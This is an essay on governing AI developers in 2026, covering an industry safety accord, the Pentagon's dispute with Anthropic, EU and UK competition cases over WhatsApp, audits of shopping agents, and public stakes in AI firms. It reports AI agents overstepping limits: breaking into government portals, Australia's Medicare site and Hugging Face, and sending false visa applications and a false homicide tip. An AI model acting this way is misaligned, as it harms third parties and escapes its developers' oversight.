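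1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Görgen notes that no public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that ignores them. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for breaking the accord but did not specify them. An arrangement with no sanction fails on the grading scale described earlier, no matter how good its audits are.

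The accord may still have some effect. An outside auditor is harder to ignore than an internal team, and companies that break a public promise can sometimes face action for deceiving consumers. The signatories also accepted that laws might follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

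The administration's tone changed ten days later. Anthropic had told the government that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website. Another false submission, a tip about a homicide, had gone to the Philadelphia police. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's newly created task force, responded that reporting such incidents and repairing the damage were "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) observe in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement applied to all AI companies but specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

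The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. One of its leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a system through which developers report breaches and other problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force didn't discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. If the system works, the government will get information that now goes only to company boards, but it will still depend on companies to notice incidents and report them honestly. OpenAI didn't notice when its agents accessed websites of two US agencies in mid-2026, and outside researchers found the intrusions.

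Foreign governments have even less to rely on. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, according to Görgen.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing and incident reports, although competition law may limit what they can agree on. They are modelling it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that nobody would oversee the new body, whereas a federal agency oversees the brokers' body and can step in if it fails.

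### Who writes the rules for a model's behaviour?

OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave, called the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for Claude. Both contain many decisions about values, including some that affect shopping.

A shop that uses Claude to serve its customers can tell it to discuss only the shop's own products. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to follow reasonable instructions like this, but also to let customers know when it can't help with something so they can look elsewhere. The shop can't have Claude deceive customers in ways that harm them. Through these rules, Anthropic has decided how far Claude should serve the business that pays for it and how far it should protect the customer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself, which matters more now that the company sells adverts.

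Both companies have consulted the public on a small scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. About half the content of the resulting rules overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's rules and later added one principle, on disability, to the rules for Claude. Anthropic employees drafted the 2026 rewrite of the constitution and asked outside experts and Claude for comments. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in several countries in 2025 and changed some of its rules in response.

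In each case the company decided whom to consult and which answers to adopt, and the public had no power to overrule it. A vote would not obviously be better. A majority might choose rules that treated a minority badly, and people who wanted a different kind of assistant would be stuck with the winning one.

Publishing the rules also gives outsiders a standard to test a model against. If a shop's AI assistant hid that it couldn't compare prices, a customer could show that it had broken Anthropic's rules. But Anthropic would judge the complaint, and the only likely penalty would be bad publicity.

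Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) would probably consider much of this debate a distraction. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, they argue that disputes over technical details, safety and regulation can serve as "decoys" that draw critics' attention away from a small network of companies and financiers gaining control of energy, chips and models. A perfectly fair constitution for Claude would indeed leave Anthropic's ownership unchanged. But their theory is hard to test, because they think even hostile criticism can help the industry. The wording of the rules also matters to customers, whoever owns the company.

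### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government has already put great pressure on one AI developer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence work.

In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the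 case, and the designation was still in force in mid-November.

The government can reasonably argue that elected officials should decide how the military fights, because they answer to voters and Anthropic's managers don't. A military that depends on a model also has good reason to worry if the supplier can alter it. The Pentagon could have dealt with both concerns by buying from someone else. Labeling a supplier a security risk when it asks for limits goes much further, because it discourages other developers from asking.

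A government could also use the majority's reasoning against any developer it disliked, because every developer that trains and updates its own model can influence that model.

Official pressure can also discourage caution. Austin recalls that Trump threatened to use the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" against developers that tried to slow AI development. The Federal Trade Commission has been investigating several of the companies that signed the accord, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force that manages the government's relations with those companies. A developer may reasonably wonder whether disagreeing with the task force will affect the investigation.

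### Do AI developers need a mandate?

On one view, a company that obeys the law and faces competition doesn't need an electoral mandate any more than a supermarket chain does. If AI developers had to obtain one, the government, which already controls the army, the police and the courts, would also control systems that answer political questions and recommend what to buy. The Pentagon dispute shows that this danger is more than theoretical. With several private developers, someone who distrusts Grok's politics can use Claude, but nobody could switch away from a single set of rules imposed by the state.

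The opposing view starts with people whom AI systems affect without their agreement. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit (leaving) from voice (complaining or voting) as responses to an organisation that treats people badly. A ChatGPT subscriber can exit by cancelling, but the Philadelphia police had no subscription to cancel when they received a false homicide tip, and neither did Australians whose health portal an agent broke into. A shop that loses customers because of an agent's ranking is in a similar position. None of them can vote for a director at any of the four companies either. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes promises by AI leaders to give away some of their wealth, but these promises don't give the recipients a say in how the models behave.

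Each argument is strongest on a different kind of decision. A developer needs no special mandate to set a token price, because its customers can compare prices and leave. But ordinary companies don't usually get to decide for themselves how much risk to impose on strangers. A car maker must meet safety standards that protect pedestrians as well as drivers, although nobody elected its managers and the government doesn't design its cars. This suggests that people outside the market need legal protection more than a vote on who runs OpenAI. Such protection is dangerous if officials can apply it selectively, so it would need published rules and courts willing to check those officials.

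Americans seem to favour more outside control of AI development. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 percent wanted immediate federal regulation of AI and 63 percent wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards were put in place. In another poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development.

Those large majorities don't settle who should be in charge, because someone can want independent standards while trusting neither the companies nor the politicians to write them. The second question mentioned slower development as a drawback, but support might fall if people also had to consider higher prices or a lead for China. The polls were also about safety, so they provide little evidence about whether people object to a developer influencing which headphones they buy.

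## What can competition law and regulation do?

Competition law can already force an AI developer to change its conduct, and in 2026 European officials used it to reopen WhatsApp to Meta's rivals. But AI developers can also do harm without keeping out rivals, by making it hard for users to leave, ranking sellers unfairly, or serving someone other than the user. These harms require different legal tools, which regulators have much less experience using on AI.

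### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

Until January 2026, people could talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia inside WhatsApp. These assistants used the interface that travel agents and other businesses use to talk to their customers. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would ban rival general-purpose assistants from 15 January 2026. After that, only its own assistant, Meta AI, remained, as the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026).

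On 24 December, before the ban took effect, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms (AGCM, 2025). Brazil's authority also secured an exemption, according to Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures*. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, took longer. It opened an investigation in December and sent Meta formal objections in February. On 4 March Meta let rivals back in for a fee. The Commission sent further objections in April, and Meta offered a month of free access in May, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

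On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that had applied before October. The order is an interim measure, which temporarily protects competition while an investigation continues. According to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the company must appear "at first sight" to have broken competition law, and waiting must risk serious and irreparable harm. Meta could face a fine of up to 10 percent of its annual turnover, plus daily penalties, if it disobeys.

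Even dominant companies can normally refuse to deal with their rivals. The main exception has been for facilities that rivals can't do without, such as the St. Louis railroad terminals. A recent European ruling on Android Auto, Google's software for cars, extended the exception to some platforms that a dominant company built for outsiders to use, as Wolters Kluwer's *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp?* explains. The European Commission relied on similar reasoning about WhatsApp, because Meta had built its business interface for other companies and had let AI assistants use it. One drawback is that companies may hesitate to open new platforms if they can't close them again.

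Meta objected that the order gives some of the world's largest companies free use of a product that others pay for. A spokesperson said a small French bakery that takes croissant orders on WhatsApp "will be picking up the tab for OpenAI", according to National Technology News' *EU moves to force Meta to restore WhatsApp AI access*. The bakery would pay more only if Meta raised its prices to cover the cost of serving the assistants, which it had chosen to serve free before October. Still, zero probably isn't the right long-term price for a service that costs money to run. By restoring the old terms, the Commission avoided having to work out a fair fee.

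Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. The full decision, published in October, rejects Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee had restored real access, as MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

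The Commission acted almost five months after the ban took effect, which is fast for a competition case but slow given how quickly AI develops. It had imposed interim measures only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. *A rare show of force* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Houthoff, calls them "historically underused".

The order also has no force outside the jurisdiction that issued it. In November Meta brought its Muse agent to British users of WhatsApp and, according to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), took steps to shut out several competing agents. The CMA opened an investigation on 9 December and may require Meta to admit those agents while it investigates, as AP's *Meta faces a UK investigation into restrictions for third-party AI agents* (2026) reports. Meta answers, correctly, that people can get AI from app stores, websites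 and many other places. But within months of its launch, Muse accounted for more orders at Forter's merchants than any other agent, which suggests that a company with billions of existing users starts with a large advantage.

American enforcers have addressed exclusion mainly through the Google search case. According to Suarez and Berger, in *Agentic AI*, the Justice Department told the court that Google planned to make Gemini the "primary agent" in its Chrome browser. Judge Mehta seemed sceptical in 2025 about extending the remedies to AI, but his final judgment covered general-purpose assistants. If the judgment survives the appeals, American developers will have some protection against exclusive deals, but only those made by Google.

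### The cost of changing agents

A user who can reach a rival agent may still not want to start again with one. An agent that has handled someone's shopping for two years has information about their shoe size, the brands they returned and how much they care about delivery times. Suppose the user would pay $60 to avoid teaching all this to a new agent, and expects to keep the new agent for a year. The old agent's developer can then charge about $5 a month more than a rival, or have the agent recommend deals that are $5 a month worse, before the user gains by switching.

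Data portability lets users take that history with them. If it cut the effort of switching to the equivalent of $12, the developer could cost a user only about $1 a month without giving them a reason to switch. European privacy law already gives people a right to receive, in machine-readable form, the data they have provided to a company. But regulators have interpreted that right to exclude what the company has inferred, and the most useful information an agent holds may be an inference, such as that someone will pay extra for longer battery life. A rival could rebuild some of these inferences from a full record of past conversations and purchases.

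Interoperability addresses a different obstacle to switching agents. A new agent may have the user's whole history and still be useless if it can't open their calendar, send a message or pay. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* for open standards that would let user-controlled agents work across companies' services. They expect agents controlled by the big platforms, or by companies trying to displace them, to increase surveillance and lock-in.

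Both remedies make private data easier to move, and therefore easier to steal. A fake shopping agent could ask for two years of somebody's conversations and get them in one file. A developer can also use security as an excuse to keep competitors out, so a regulator would have to judge whether each restriction is necessary, which took years in the airline case.

### Does the Digital Markets Act cover AI?

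The EU's Digital Markets Act was meant to avoid long cases by setting duties in advance. These duties apply only to companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers for a "core platform service". These services include operating systems, browsers, search engines, cloud computing and virtual assistants, but not AI models. The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that handles requests and, based on them, gives access to other services or controls devices. An agent that books hotels seems to fit this definition, but a chatbot that only answers questions may not.

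The Act affects agents on phones and computers even without a designated assistant. As Bostoen and Krämer (2025) explain in *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, a gatekeeper that controls an operating system must let users remove its pre-installed agent unless the agent is essential. It must also give competing agents the same access to the device's features as its own. If the Commission designates the gatekeeper's own agent as a virtual assistant, browser or search engine, the gatekeeper must also show users a screen for choosing between agents.

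Bostoen and Krämer thought in 2025 that this coverage was sufficient for the market at the time. Their project had support or input from Meta, the chip company Qualcomm and three regulators. *AI tools under the antitrust spotlight*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, instead describes the Act's rules as static and apparently ill-equipped for the problems in AI markets. The WhatsApp case supports that criticism. The Act requires large messaging services to work with other messaging services but doesn't explicitly require them to admit AI assistants, which may be why the Commission used ordinary competition law instead.

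Cloud marketplaces are another doubtful case. A business can rent models from many developers through a single cloud account, and a small developer may depend on these marketplaces to find customers. Cloud computing is on the Act's list, but a cloud company has duties only once the Commission designates it. In July 2026 the Autorité de la concurrence urged the Commission to continue its investigations into cloud services and to consider treating marketplaces for AI models as core platform services. The Autorité wants developers to have guaranteed access to any marketplace the Commission designates, and fair visibility on it.

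### How to audit a live agent

The Digital Markets Act also bans a gatekeeper from ranking its own products above similar ones from other companies. Its definition of ranking applies even when the service presents only one result, so it could cover an agent that picks a single pair of headphones. But this ban doesn't stop an agent from favouring whichever shop pays the highest commission. The Act's separate requirement that ranking conditions be fair and non-discriminatory might stop that, but regulators would have to decide what those words mean for an agent.

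Disclosure rules are harder to apply to AI models than to online marketplaces. EU consumer law requires marketplaces to tell shoppers the main factors behind their rankings, which a marketplace can look up in its own software. Nobody specified how much weight GPT-4.1 should give to the top row of a page, so its developer would have to measure that preference to describe it truthfully.

An auditor could do this with the ACES method, which shuffles products at random and records what the agent buys. The auditor can't shuffle the products on a real website, so it would need its own test shop or a marketplace's help. Shopify would be well placed to test for the influence of money, because it tells agents the commission on each promoted product. It could vary the commissions at random while keeping prices and products the same. If sales rose and fell with the commission, the test would show that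 money was affecting the agent's choices, whether or not anyone intended it.

The number of trials depends on how small a bias the auditor wants to find. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the agent chooses a product at a low commission and *p*₂ the chance at a high one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent standard of significance, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

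trials. The table starts from a product that the agent chooses one time in eight and uses EY's estimate of $1.20 for a complex agent task.

| Chance of selection rises from 12.5% to | Trials in each group | Cost of both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5% | 223 | $535 |
| 15% | 2,972 | $7,133 |
| 13.5% | 17,731 | $42,554 |

Testing four agents in eight product categories for a shift of 2.5 points would cost about $230,000, and the auditor would have to repeat the tests after each major update. A regulator could afford that, but a small shop that suspects an agent of leaving it out could not. At the 5 percent standard, 32 comparisons would produce one or two false alarms on average even if every agent were unbiased, so the auditor should repeat any test that finds a problem before accusing anybody.

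The French authority put 550 shopping questions to AI systems, an early example of a regulator doing its own testing, but this wasn't a randomised experiment. A full audit would need to be randomised and to use accounts that look like real customers'. Otherwise a developer could recognise the test accounts and treat them better, much as carmakers have cheated on emissions tests.

An audit can measure bias, but someone still has to decide how much is acceptable. Developers couldn't obey a rule that allowed none, because instructing a model to ignore its biases doesn't remove all of them. A workable rule might ban any measurable effect of payments, since developers can keep payments from influencing the model, and require developers to publish and reduce effects that come from training.

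### A duty to the user

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, is legally required to put another person's interests ahead of their own. Fiduciaries generally need that person's informed consent to act where they have a conflict of interest or to profit from their position. If a fiduciary makes a secret profit, a court can order them to hand it over even if the other person can't prove a loss.

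That last rule would suit AI shopping well. In the earlier example, an agent earned its developer a $1.50 commission by sending the user to a $100 pair of headphones instead of the same pair at $95. The user will probably never find out about the $95 offer, so they can't show that they lost $5. Under a fiduciary duty, they would need to show only that the developer took a commission without their informed consent. Nobody would sue over $1.50, but a regulator or a group of users could sue over the $15 million in commissions from ten million such orders.

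Sally Hubbard's report for the Open Markets Institute offers lawmakers a choice between ensuring that agents work for their users and ensuring that users understand when an agent is working for a corporation. The second option is weaker but easier to enact, and it relies on people reading a notice. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has warned that agents could nudge people toward worse deals or quietly put their makers' interests first, according to *UK regulator warns AI agents may exploit consumers, not protect them* (2026).

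Loyalty is harder to define for an agent than for a lawyer, who can ask a client what they want before each important step. An agent may ask too, but Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* points out that whether it pauses for approval or completes the task alone is a design choice, and that it matters who makes that choice. A user who gave no instructions about battery life can't easily say whether an agent was disloyal if it paid $15 extra for a longer-lasting battery. A duty of care, which requires reasonable competence, might cover careless defaults, but courts would have to work out what competence means for software.

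The duty would also have drawbacks. A developer that couldn't keep commissions would have to charge its users or rely on clearly separate adverts, and people who can't pay might lose access to good agents. The duty also wouldn't help the unfairly ranked shop, because the agent owes its loyalty to the buyer. *Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025), a law review article, combines fiduciary agents with interoperability, because even a perfectly loyal agent is little use if the platforms where its user shops can refuse to deal with it.

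### French and American proposals

The Autorité de la concurrence made six recommendations in its July 2026 opinion.

| | What the authority recommends |
|---|---|
| 1 | Apply existing laws fully, try non-binding guidance first, and make any new rules at EU level |
| 2 | Watch big companies' stakes in rival agent developers, users' real ability to choose another agent, and the factors that decide what agents recommend |
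| 3 | Protect agent developers' access to customers, especially through cloud marketplaces |
| 4 | Help users compare offers, through education, enforcement of consumer law and technical study of agents |
| 5 | Make agents work with large companies' services, and let users move their data between agents |
| 6 | Develop standards for agent commerce openly, so that no dominant company controls them |

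The authority prefers existing law partly because new rules take too long to write for a fast-moving industry. Most of the companies and organisations it consulted also wanted the rules to stay stable. But the authority addresses its fifth recommendation to the companies, with no penalty for ignoring it. The WhatsApp case gives some reason to doubt that a recommendation will be enough. Meta offered paid access after the Commission's first formal objections and a month of free access after the second, and the Commission still thought it needed a binding order.

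In November 2026 the Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* based its own policy recommendations on a more pessimistic diagnosis. In an article about the report, Colville argues that personal agents are entering markets with established monopolies, which can connect an agent to products that nobody else owns. A chart with the article lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft ones around those companies' assistants, from email and maps to Windows. If this diagnosis is right, remedies that deal only with the agent will fail, because the advantage comes from the phone, browser and inbox around it. The diagnosis fits Google, Microsoft and Meta much better than OpenAI and Anthropic, which gained their users without owning any of these things.

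### The argument for waiting

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) argues that the Digital Markets Act reflects lawmakers' experience with an earlier generation of technology companies. ICLE sees no reason to assume that AI will develop in the same way. A regulator that expects another Google may design rules for a monopoly that never forms, and those rules may discourage the newcomers whose competition would have prevented it.

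Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the market for agents will tip, that tipping would cost consumers $10 billion, and that a rule would halve the chance. The rule is then worth $1 billion on average. If the rule would also cost consumers $1.5 billion by keeping companies from launching some products, consumers are better off without it. If the chance of tipping is 40 percent, the rule is worth $2 billion, and consumers are better off with it. Nobody knows the real figures, so much of the disagreement between ICLE and its opponents is about how likely tipping is.

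Ribera thinks regulators often can't repair the damage later, and that competition authorities' slowness in earlier technology markets may have let dominant companies become too entrenched to challenge. The Google case supports her view, since the order to share search data came more than a decade after Google came to dominate search. ICLE could reply that AI has become Google's most serious competitor.

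ICLE accepts that established companies have a strong incentive to build AI into their existing products, which is the problem on WhatsApp. Its argument is therefore much stronger against a new licensing system than against the June order, which only made Meta return to its earlier terms for a limited time. Such an order would do little harm if it turned out to be wrong, while a licensing system, like the old trucking permits, would be much harder to undo.

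### Should developers be allowed to agree on safety?

Competition law may also prevent agreements that would make AI safer. Suppose three developers each believe that their next model needs another three months of testing, but any of them would lose customers by waiting alone. They would all prefer to wait together, but competition law is meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. American companies that make illegal agreements can face private lawsuits for three times the damage. In 2023 Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on how far developers could coordinate on safety under existing law. An antitrust exemption would go further by removing the legal risk for the agreements it covered.

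Critics call this a cartel because an agreement to delay has the same effect on customers whether its purpose is safety or profit. If quality-adjusted prices halve every year, as the OECD's index suggests, a three-month freeze leaves them about 19 percent higher than they would otherwise be. The companies could also agree on safety tests that smaller rivals can't afford. Their industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, brings together the three developers that serve more than 84 percent of AI assistant users. The critics' fear has a precedent, since railroads won an exemption in 1948 that let them agree on freight rates under a regulator's supervision.

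Several narrower arrangements would avoid a general exemption:

- Congress could protect only the exchange of particular information. A 2015 law did this for cybersecurity threats, said explicitly that price-fixing remained illegal, and included an expiry date.
- Developers could describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department, which can state in advance whether it intends to challenge it. This costs little, but it doesn't stop private lawsuits.
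- A standards body that is open to everyone affected could write the tests. A 2004 law already shields such bodies from triple damages, though not the companies that take part in them.
- The government could require the tests or the delay itself, so that the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything.

Sharing information would be enough for many of the incidents of 2026. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other developers needed to know how it had happened, but not OpenAI's prices or release dates. A joint pause, however, can't work without an agreement on when to release. If a pause is ever necessary, a government order would be safer for competition than a private deal, since officials could apply it to every developer and courts could review it. It would also give the government more control over AI, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that hard to recommend without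 strong limits.

### Lower prices or better terms?

More competition between agents should lower what users pay, but it may do little for merchants. Suppose an agent's developer collects $30 a year in merchant fees for each user and spends $20 serving that user. A developer without serious rivals keeps the $10 difference. If users can switch easily, developers will compete for them with better service or cash rewards until most of the $10 has gone to the users. Merchants still pay the $30, because each agent remains the only way to reach the people who use it.

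Portability can make agents cheaper without weakening their power over sellers. Sellers would gain more if people used several agents at once, because a seller that left one agent could still reach its customers through another. Interoperability makes it easier to use several agents by letting them work with the same calendar, messages and payment details. Most AI users currently stick to one app.

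Access orders mainly affect the terms between a platform and competing developers. Non-discrimination rules and duties of loyalty extend to how an agent treats sellers and its own user, and both depend on audits to detect violations. None of these tools yet deals well with the values an agent assumes when its user hasn't stated a preference, because such an assumption can shift millions of sales without favouring the developer or breaking a promise to anyone.

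One British case directly concerns whether a company's terms are fair. Bot Mutiny's *UK CMA Opens Investigation Into Meta's Commercial Terms* (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 the CMA began investigating the commercial terms that Meta requires businesses to accept. The terms might allow Meta to gather material from the sites of publishers and other companies and use it to build its own services, including AI features. Meta had planned to revise the terms on 20 November but put the revision on hold. The CMA must establish that Meta is dominant, and then that the terms are an abuse of that position. If it succeeds, it may have to decide what a fair exchange would be between a publisher that needs Meta's audience and a developer that wants the publisher's text, with no earlier price of zero to fall back on.

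## Could the public own or govern AI developers?

Regulators can forbid an AI developer to do certain things, but they don't share in its profits or decide what its models are for. Several proposals would give the public a share of the profits or a say in decisions, such as how much weight a developer's shopping agent gives to price. Ordinary shares usually carry some of both, but a company can separate them, as Anthropic did when it issued Amazon and Google shares without general voting rights.

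| Proposal | Share in the profits | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund, with 5 percent of its shares | Yes, for whoever the fund pays | No |
| One SpaceX share for every American child | Yes | Almost none |
| A 5 percent government stake in AI companies | Yes | Only if the shares carry votes |
| A special tax on AI companies | Yes | No |
| A publicly funded model | There may be no profits | Over that model only |
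| A citizens' assembly | No | Yes, if someone has to follow its decisions |

### The share offers of 2026

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced in October that the company would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The fund might make large donations to charities or directly pay particular groups, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. The company ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving.

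Anthropic wholly owns the fund. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), from a website built with Anthropic's model, quotes the company's stock-market filing. Under the terms in the filing, Anthropic's board decides on payouts until it approves a governance structure. The announcement had made the commitment subject to shareholders' approval. Eight days later, the filing reported that the company had already contributed 846,840,960 shares and did not mention a vote.

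The board may add up to 2 percent more each time the share price rises 50 percent above the last milestone, starting from the $83 offer price. The first milestone is $124.50 and the second is $186.75. The price has to close above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days. Even if it does, the board can decline to add anything.

Anthropic's founders earlier pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and its staff pledged donations that the company matches. Anthropic counts these pledges and its new public benefit fund together as roughly 20 percent of its shares, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The donors will choose most of the recipients.

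Elon Musk responded that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public. The next day he promised to give one of his own SpaceX shares to "every kid in America" in 2027, and called it "the first of many". He didn't say whether this covered everyone under 18 or only citizens (Berkowitz, 2026, *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America*). SpaceX owns xAI, but the shares would mostly be a stake in its rocket and satellite business.

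Sam Altman wants each leading AI company to give 5 percent of its shares to the US government, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes more than a year of talks with the White House about a donation of 1 to 5 percent, which would cost taxpayers nothing. According to VandeHei and Allen, Altman has in mind something like Alaska's state fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend, and the plan would probably need approval from Congress. These are press accounts of an idea under discussion, which is a much weaker commitment than the shares Anthropic has already set aside.

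The next table shows what each offer would be worth if shared equally. The figures are based on an assumed yearly payout of 4 percent, about what a carefully managed endowment can spend without shrinking.

| | Total value | Shared among | Each person's part | Yearly payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund at $83 a share | $70 billion | 340 million Americans | $207 | $8 |
| 5 percent of a $2 trillion company | $100 billion | 340 million Americans | About $290 | $12 |
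| 20 percent of a $2 trillion company | $400 billion | 340 million Americans | About $1,180 | $47 |
| Musk's gift at $146.03 a share | $10.5 billion | 72 million children | $146 | $6 |

Alaska's fund can pay far more because it holds over $80 billion for about 740,000 people, or more than $100,000 each. A 5 percent stake in one AI company can't pay that much per person across a whole country, but it could make a difference to a smaller group. For example, $4 billion a year would give 400,000 displaced workers $10,000 each.

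The payouts are also small compared with what an agent's decisions can cost. In the earlier example, an agent that left out the cheaper headphone shop cost its user about $35, nearly three times the $12 yearly payout. Shareholders could use votes to demand better recommendations, but these offers give them few. Anthropic's fund holds non-voting shares, which, according to the company's filing, generally gain a vote when they pass to an unaffiliated owner. Americans who received them directly could therefore vote, but the founders would still hold a majority of the general vote. SpaceX's young shareholders would have at most 72 million shares, while Musk owns billions.

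### Can the government own what it regulates?

The Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) calls government stakes in AI companies "fundamentally unworkable". The most obvious problem is the conflict of interest, which *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also raises. A government that owned part of OpenAI would gain when the company's value rose, but would also have to decide whether to delay its models, fine it or let a rival use its data.

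Suppose a government owns 5 percent of a $2 trillion AI company, and a safety rule would delay a new model and cut the company's value by 10 percent. The government's stake would lose $10 billion. The rule might still be well worth it, but the loss would appear in the national accounts at once, while nobody would see the accidents it prevented.

The best reply is that governments already have a financial interest in companies' profits through taxes. The US government's 21 percent corporate tax gives it up to 21 cents of each extra dollar of profit. A 5 percent stake would add 5 percent of the remaining 79 cents, bringing the total to about 25 cents. If a 21-cent interest doesn't make regulation impossible, it's hard to see why a 25-cent interest would.

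However, the tax applies to every company, while the government would own stakes in only some, so it would earn more if customers stayed with those companies than if they moved to a newcomer. Altman's suggestion that all the leading developers contribute would remove the reason to favour one leading developer over another, but it would give the government a reason to protect the whole group.

Norway avoids much of this problem. Its oil fund owns small stakes in thousands of companies but invests only abroad, so it doesn't own the companies that Norway regulates at home. The United States couldn't copy that and still give Americans a share of American AI. It could instead put non-voting shares in an independent fund that had no contact with regulators and had to pay everyone equally. Officials would have fewer ways to use the stake for political purposes, but the public would have no say in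 the companies. Voting shares would make the conflict worse, because the same politicians could give orders both as owners and as regulators.

A government may go easy on an industry for reasons other than ownership. Austin quotes a Federal Trade Commission official who said "We need to win this SI race absolutely" (SI means super intelligence). The agency was investigating the companies at the time and owned no part of them.

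Taxes can share the gains without any of these arrangements. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei suggested paying for a universal basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. A tax applies even to companies that never offered to donate, and Congress can change the rate. It also raises money as soon as a company makes a profit, whereas a fund that holds shares in companies that reinvest all their profits has to sell shares to make payments. A stake can raise money sooner than a tax if investors expect huge profits that are still years away, since the fund can sell some of its shares now.

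### Switzerland's public model

A government can pay for a model of its own instead of buying into private developers. In September 2025, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers also published the training methods and the means to rebuild the training data, which most open-weight developers do not release. They excluded text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even if they had collected it before the site opted out.

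The technical report *Apertus* (2025) estimates that the larger model would take about 90 days to train on 4,096 Nvidia chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, the computing would cost about $18 million, or $2 for each Swiss resident. This leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of the supercomputer, so the full cost was higher, but still far below what private developers spend on frontier models.

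The money paid for a useful model that was well behind the best. On tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the larger Apertus model scored about the same as a model of the same size that Meta had released a year earlier, but it was weaker at mathematics and programming. Its training text covered an unusually wide range of languages, more than 1,000, including Romansh and Swiss German. The telecoms company Swisscom offers it to businesses, and a nonprofit project called Public AI lets anyone use it free, but both services have far fewer users than ChatGPT.

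A public model that trails the frontier may be good enough for a hospital that wants to summarise letters without sending them to an American company. The gap matters more for an agent that has to compare shops, resist fake reviews and complete a purchase. A government could narrow the gap by spending more, while deliberately staying behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $250 million sixteen months later.

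Private open-weight models already provide a cheap alternative, which weakens the case for a public one. But their developers can stop publishing them, and outsiders usually can't see the training data. With Apertus, a public model, a researcher who found a bias toward one brand could check whether it came from the training data. Apertus would also give users an alternative if private developers all adopted terms they disliked.

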